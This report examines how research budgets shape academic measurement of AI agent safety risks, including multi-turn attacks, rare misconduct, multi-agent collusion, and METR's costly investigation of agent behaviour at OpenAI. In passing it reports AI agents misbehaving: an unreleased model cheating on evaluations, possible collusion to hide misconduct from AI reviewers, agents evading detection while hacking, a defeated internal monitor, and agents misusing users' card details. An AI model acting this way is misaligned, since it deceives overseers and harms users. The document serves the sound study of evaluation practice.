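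Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI, then returned twice, for a total of six days. They used the extra visits to review more data and run more experiments because the first dataset had limitations, according to METR's report, quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

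The work reportedly used about $400,000 of API credits in those six days. That is ten times HAL's cost for nine benchmarks and over 250 times the stated cost of Risky-Bench. METR uses donated credits, so it may not have paid this amount itself.

If each of the attack's 17,600 actions took up 2,000 tokens, having a model read them all once would have cost only about $176 at $5 per million tokens. The investigators must have examined far more material, gone over it many times, or spent much of the money on experiments. Unlike benchmark evaluators, who know in advance what to look for and can write a judge prompt for it, investigators have to find out what happened and then test competing explanations.

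The analysis was also unreliable despite the spending. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which the team said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* raised the more serious problem that the model doing the analysis was also responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If models were cooperating to hide misconduct, the method would fail when it mattered most. Having people check a random sample of the records would give some protection but take more staff time. Using another company's model might also help, but OpenAI would have to agree to share confidential records with a competitor.

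Two months' work under METR's October 2026 proposal for fuller assessments would reportedly cost over $10 million. At the daily rate of the six-day investigation, 60 days would cost about $4 million, so the estimate must include heavier use or other expenses. METR wants outside researchers to have about as much access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI agreed in November to a narrower METR assessment than the one proposed.

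METR can consider work on this scale because it has far more money than a university group. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A two-month investigation costing $10 million would use about 14% of that.

Hiring constrains METR as well as money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, Business Standard reports. Some valuable safety tests depend more on skilled people and access than on tokens. In one, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

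## Do budgets bias which agent risks academics measure?

A small budget could bias research on agent safety in two ways. It could distort how a group measures the risk it has chosen, for example by ending attempts before an agent misbehaves. It could also lead the group to study a different risk. A group that wants to know whether agents collude might study injected instructions instead, because testing for those costs less than a tenth as much. There is good evidence for the first kind of bias and much less for the second.

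### How small budgets distort a measurement

Short tests tend to miss unsafe behaviour. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated attacker tried to provoke agents into unsafe behaviour in 180 scenarios. It succeeded in 43.3% of them when limited to four turns and 49.4% when limited to ten. In scenarios designed to test whether agents become unstable over time, the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another test of agents in long interactions, reports larger effects. GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 5% of cases with one turn and 22% with the full number of turns, while Mistral Large 3's rate rose from 18% to 58%.

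Giving an agent more turns doesn't always change the result. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that a small open-weight model kept failing retail tasks even with more turns, and attributed the failures to weak reasoning.

Fixed attacks also make agents look safer than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved unsafely in 1% of *BLINDSPOT* cases when the attacker ignored its replies and in 4% when the attacker adapted to them. An adaptive attacker costs more because a second model has to read each reply and write the next message.

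Testing only cheap models can instead overstate risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in 41% of the full-length *BLINDSPOT* cases, about ten times the rate for Opus 4.6. A group that could afford only Haiku would greatly overstate the risk if it presented its result as a finding about agents in general. Such generalisations are common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education draw conclusions about AI in general. For misconduct that takes skill, such as escaping from an isolated environment, testing only cheap models would understate the risk because those models would fail even if they tried.

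Free access can also distort results. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of reliability on long tasks, three models hit their free daily quotas during the short tasks and were never tested on the long ones, so their scores were too high.

### The argument that budgets decide which risks groups study

The claim that cost leaves some risks unstudied depends on four premises:

1. Some agent risks cost much more to measure than others.
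2. Academic budgets are too small for the expensive ones.
3. Groups respond by changing the question, instead of only testing fewer models or making fewer attempts.
4. Nobody else publishes the results that academics leave out.

If only the fourth premise is false, academics still avoid risks that are expensive to measure, but the field as a whole does not. That division of labour may be sensible.

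The first premise is largely true. The previous section's estimates ranged from about $1,300 for testing injected instructions to $106,000 for testing rare misconduct in long tasks. But much of that range comes from how precise the answer has to be. Running five groups of ten agents would cost about $900 and could be enough to show that agents sometimes collude, though not how often. A research team with little money can therefore often run a small version of an expensive study instead of dropping the topic.

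### Do academic budgets bind?

The main survey of academic computing covered hardware and is old, though *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited it in November 2026. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Of these, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower. They recruited respondents by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so researchers who were short of computing power may have been more likely to answer. Researchers with no cloud budget may still have money for API calls, and there seems to be no comparable survey of API budgets.

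More recent evidence on research funding is less direct. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26% the year before. Over the latest year of a survey of US computing departments, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but barely changed at the 25th.

A group may also have money that it can't spend on tokens. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), research grants are rarely set up to pay for API services. University computing centres can provide open-weight models instead, but their budgets are limited too. In June 2026, the German centre NHR@FAU (2026) removed several large models, including Kimi K2.6, because it had found no more sponsors for hardware. Access to computing is worse in poorer countries.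 *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

Credits from model providers illustrate the first two premises together. Anthropic offers safety researchers $1,000 of API credits, and more in rare cases (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after a year. At the costs estimated earlier, $1,000 pays for about 570 short attempts or 28 attempts of 200 steps. If the agent never misbehaves in these attempts, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is about 0.5% for the short attempts and about 10% for the long ones. A $1,000 grant can therefore support a useful study of injected instructions but only a pilot study of misconduct in long tasks.

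Some academic groups can spend thousands of dollars on evaluations. HAL cost $40,000, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an API bill of about $7,500 for its main runs on two commercial models. Hugging Face says academic groups now hit budget limits before technical ones, but it cites no survey of them. Budgets probably limit many groups, but nobody has measured how many.

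Tight budgets may be one reason papers test outdated models, but there are other possible explanations. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each of 12,668 papers with the best model available when its experiments took place. On a capability index where GPT-5 scores 150, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about four points a year. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

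Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays, the cost of API access and poor reporting as possible causes, but don't estimate how much each contributes. Cost doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 was still the second most common main model in papers from early 2026, although OpenAI launched it at $30 per million input tokens, 24 times the launch price of GPT-5. Researchers who chose it over GPT-5 were not saving money on tokens, though some may have used it through a subscription. Others may have finished their experiments long before publication.

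### Do groups change the question?

Many papers say that cost limited their experiments, but they usually describe cutting models or repeated runs. The following four studies did this and kept their original questions. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested whether agents still refuse harmful requests after reading very long texts, and left out Claude models "due to limited budget". *Beyond pass@1* covered ten open-weight models and no closed ones because of cost and reproducibility. *MemRiskBench* (2026), on risks in long tasks, covered only five models with under 8 billion parameters because of the limits of a consumer graphics card. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), three of the 16 models ran only once because of the compute budget.

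Fewer papers describe dropping a setting. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence against injected instructions, using a small Qwen model as the agent. It excluded travel tasks because the agent fell into such long loops that the test became too expensive. The study still tested injected instructions in other settings, but not in the one where the agent ran longest.

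Cost has also stopped groups from asking follow-up questions, such as whether HAL's agents would have succeeded if someone had corrected their errors. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI made Code-Dev, the version of PaperBench that doesn't run the agents' code, because many groups could not afford the full benchmark. Cost clearly changed what the benchmark measures in this case, though PaperBench tests an ability rather than a risk.

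None of these papers describes a group dropping one risk to study another that was cheaper to measure. This is only weak evidence against the third premise, because groups don't write papers about ideas they abandon at the planning stage.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that only well-resourced groups carry out evaluations that need a lot of money or time, and that the field then favours whatever is easy to measure. Their own study is a partial counter-example, because they compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API on questions about safety and bias even though the website was difficult to automate. Their resources were limited, so they used 401 questions instead of the full benchmarks, but they kept the comparison they wanted to make.

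The coverage of existing benchmarks fits the third premise but doesn't prove it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations use a fixed attack, and that benchmarks such as AgentHarm test only single agents. Testing groups of agents or adaptive attackers is expensive, but the survey doesn't attribute these gaps to cost.

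### Does anyone else publish what academics leave out?

The fourth premise is false as a general claim, because better-funded organisations do publish some of the expensive work. AISI has published results from hacking tests with very high token limits. METR has assessed the risks of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Business Standard reports that METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations.

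A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. An investigation of one incident can show that a group of agents misbehaved, but not how often ordinary groups do. Developers have published rates for some kinds of misconduct, sometimes without the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret the rates. Nobody seems to publish regular, independent estimates of how often agents misbehave in groups or in very long tasks. Outside organisations can't produce such estimates whenever they like, because their access to leading models still depends on the developers' discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

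### Explanations other than cost

Lack of access explains some gaps better than cost does. No academic budget can buy a company's internal logs or a model it has not released. Anthropic's credit programme excludes non-public models and gives no exemption from the usage policy, so a researcher who deliberately provokes harmful behaviour risks enforcement action. OpenAI's July 2026 offer of free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics is aimed at mathematics and science, and doesn't provide the model weights and training data that researchers who study AI have asked for (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). But lack of access can't explain why academics would neglect tests of groups of agents built from public models.

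A shortage of skilled people may matter more than money, even for tests that anyone could run. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 when its chief executive described its difficulty in hiring. If an organisation with tens of millions of dollars can't find enough people to do this work, free tokens won't be enough for a university group. The comparison is imperfect because METR competes for experienced researchers, while universities can train students. Time is scarce at universities too. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time above lack of funding as a barrier to research with human participants. Agent tests don't need participants, but someone still has to build the environments and read the records.

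Deadlines favour studies that a group can finish in a few months. In *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the National Science Foundation, one researcher described how hard it was to share computers before conference deadlines. A group with an API can run many attempts in parallel, so building and checking the tasks is more likely to be the slow part of agent tests. A group can start using AgentHarm immediately, but might need months to build a realistic workplace for ten agents. The experts surveyed in *Studying People to Study AI* did not rate publication pressure highly as a constraint overall, although it was a serious one for some.

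Short tasks are also easier to score. A program can check whether an agent sent a password to the wrong address. Researchers deciding whether ten agents colluded first have to agree on what counts as collusion and then read the agents' messages. Once a benchmark for an easily scored risk exists, other groups build on it, as *When Refusals Fail* did with AgentHarm. Researchers would therefore have reason to prefer easily scored risks even if tokens were free.

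These explanations are hard to separate from cost because risks that are expensive to test also tend to be hard to test for other reasons. A test of collusion uses more tokens than a test of injected instructions, takes longer to build and is harder to score. Extra money could help with all three problems if a research group could spend it on staff, but API credits would help only with token use.

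### Cheap tests, falling prices and old logs

Many safety tests cost less than a month of a doctoral student's pay. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how well agents avoid detection while hacking, made 771 attempts with eight models and scored them with three judges for $345. If a student earns $3,000 a month, that is less than four days' pay. Risky-Bench's stated cost of $1,500 is two weeks' pay. The test of rare misconduct in long tasks would cost almost three years' pay.

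Low-cost studies show that a small group can do useful safety research, but they don't rule out that cost affects which topics groups choose. Most published academic tests would be cheap if groups avoided expensive topics, but also if good tests rarely needed much money.

Because prices are falling, academics may delay measuring the risks that are expensive to test rather than neglect them entirely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a fixed budget has bought better results every year so far. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a $106,000 test would cost $11,000 to $21,000 after one year and $1,000 to $4,000 after two. Even if prices for agents fall that fast, academics would be studying models one or two years old, and new kinds of misconduct may appear first in the newest models.

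Cheaper models can show some of the same failures as expensive ones. In *BLINDSPOT*, both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes behaved unsafely, so a group could have discovered the problem by testing only Haiku, the cheaper model. It would have had to test Opus to learn how often Opus behaved unsafely.

Logs paid for as part of capability tests have also revealed risky behavior at little extra cost. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had used the wrong credit card to book flights. Accuracy scores could not have shown how serious this was because, as the team points out, web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details.

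Searching logs weakens the argument that cost causes academics to neglect some risks, but only for risks that could arise in the original tasks. HAL had no cybersecurity tasks, and its benchmarks don't test groups of agents. The team checked a sample of the flagged records, which shows how often the flags were right but not how many cases the search missed. Rates calculated from the flags could therefore be too low.

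### The likely effect on each kind of risk

| Kind of risk | Likely effect of small budgets | Evidence that cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and injected instructions | Overstatement for leading models if groups test only cheap ones; understatement if the attacks are fixed | Good |
| Misconduct late in long tasks | Understatement | Good |
| Rare misconduct | Understatement, often as a reported rate of zero; overstatement if nobody checks the judge's false alarms | Good |
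| Dangerous abilities | Understatement, because of low token limits and weaker models | Good |
| Misconduct in groups of agents | Neglect | Plausible but untested |
| Misconduct by unreleased models | Neglect by academics | Weak, since they lack access |
| Careless conduct in ordinary tasks | Neglect, because scores hide it | Weak, since existing logs are cheap to search |

The first four rows concern errors in measuring a risk a group has already chosen to study. A group could correct some of them by repeating a small part of its experiment with longer attempts or a better model, and reporting the difference. This check can't reveal a topic the group never studied.

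### Studies that could separate cost from its rivals

To test whether credits change what groups study, researchers would need to compare recipients, before and after they receive credits, with similar groups that applied and were turned down. Looking only at recipients would be simpler but misleading, because prices and popular research topics change over the same period. There should be plenty of rejected applicants, since Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. But Anthropic chooses applicants partly by whether it considers their topic a high priority, so recipients and rejected applicants may already have planned to study different risks.

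A funder could solve this problem by removing the weak applications and awarding credits by lottery among the rest. Before the draw, every team would state which risks it planned to study with the credits and which without them. Two years later, researchers would count how many winners and losers had worked on long tasks or groups of agents. If cost decides which risks teams study, the winners should have done so more often. If the obstacles are staff, access or scoring, the credits should make little difference.

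If 10% of research groups would study a risk that is expensive to measure without credits and 30% would with them, the lottery would need about 60 research groups in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $20,000 per winner, the credits would cost $1.2 million. Existing $1,000 grants are too small for a fair test because each would pay for only about five groups of ten agents.

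The funder would also have to check that the winners could use their credits. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. She also describes her attempt to use a free AI workspace for 25 people. University policy required approval even for free tools, and 18 days after her request she had received no substantive answer. She proposes recording how many awards lead to any use, how long first use takes, whether the institution has cleared the work and whether use continues. Without such records, a study could conclude that money makes no difference when slow approval had kept the winners from using their credits.

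Additional arms could test the rival explanations. Some groups could receive an engineer's time worth as much as the credits, and others access to company logs or an unreleased model. If engineers changed what groups studied and credits did not, the shortage of skilled staff would be the better explanation. The arm with company access would be the hardest to arrange, because a developer would have to agree to share its data with groups chosen by lottery.

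Price cuts offer a cheaper but less reliable test. If cost limits long agent studies, the number using o3 should have grown faster after OpenAI cut its price by 80% than the number using models whose prices stayed the same. But a company may cut a model's price just as a better one appears, and researchers may then move to the new model.

To find studies that groups have already abandoned, which none of these designs would detect, researchers could compare old grant proposals with the papers that followed and ask the applicants why any planned experiments were dropped. They could also ask groups to choose among $20,000 of credits, six months of an engineer's time and access to internal logs, and to name the study they would do with each.
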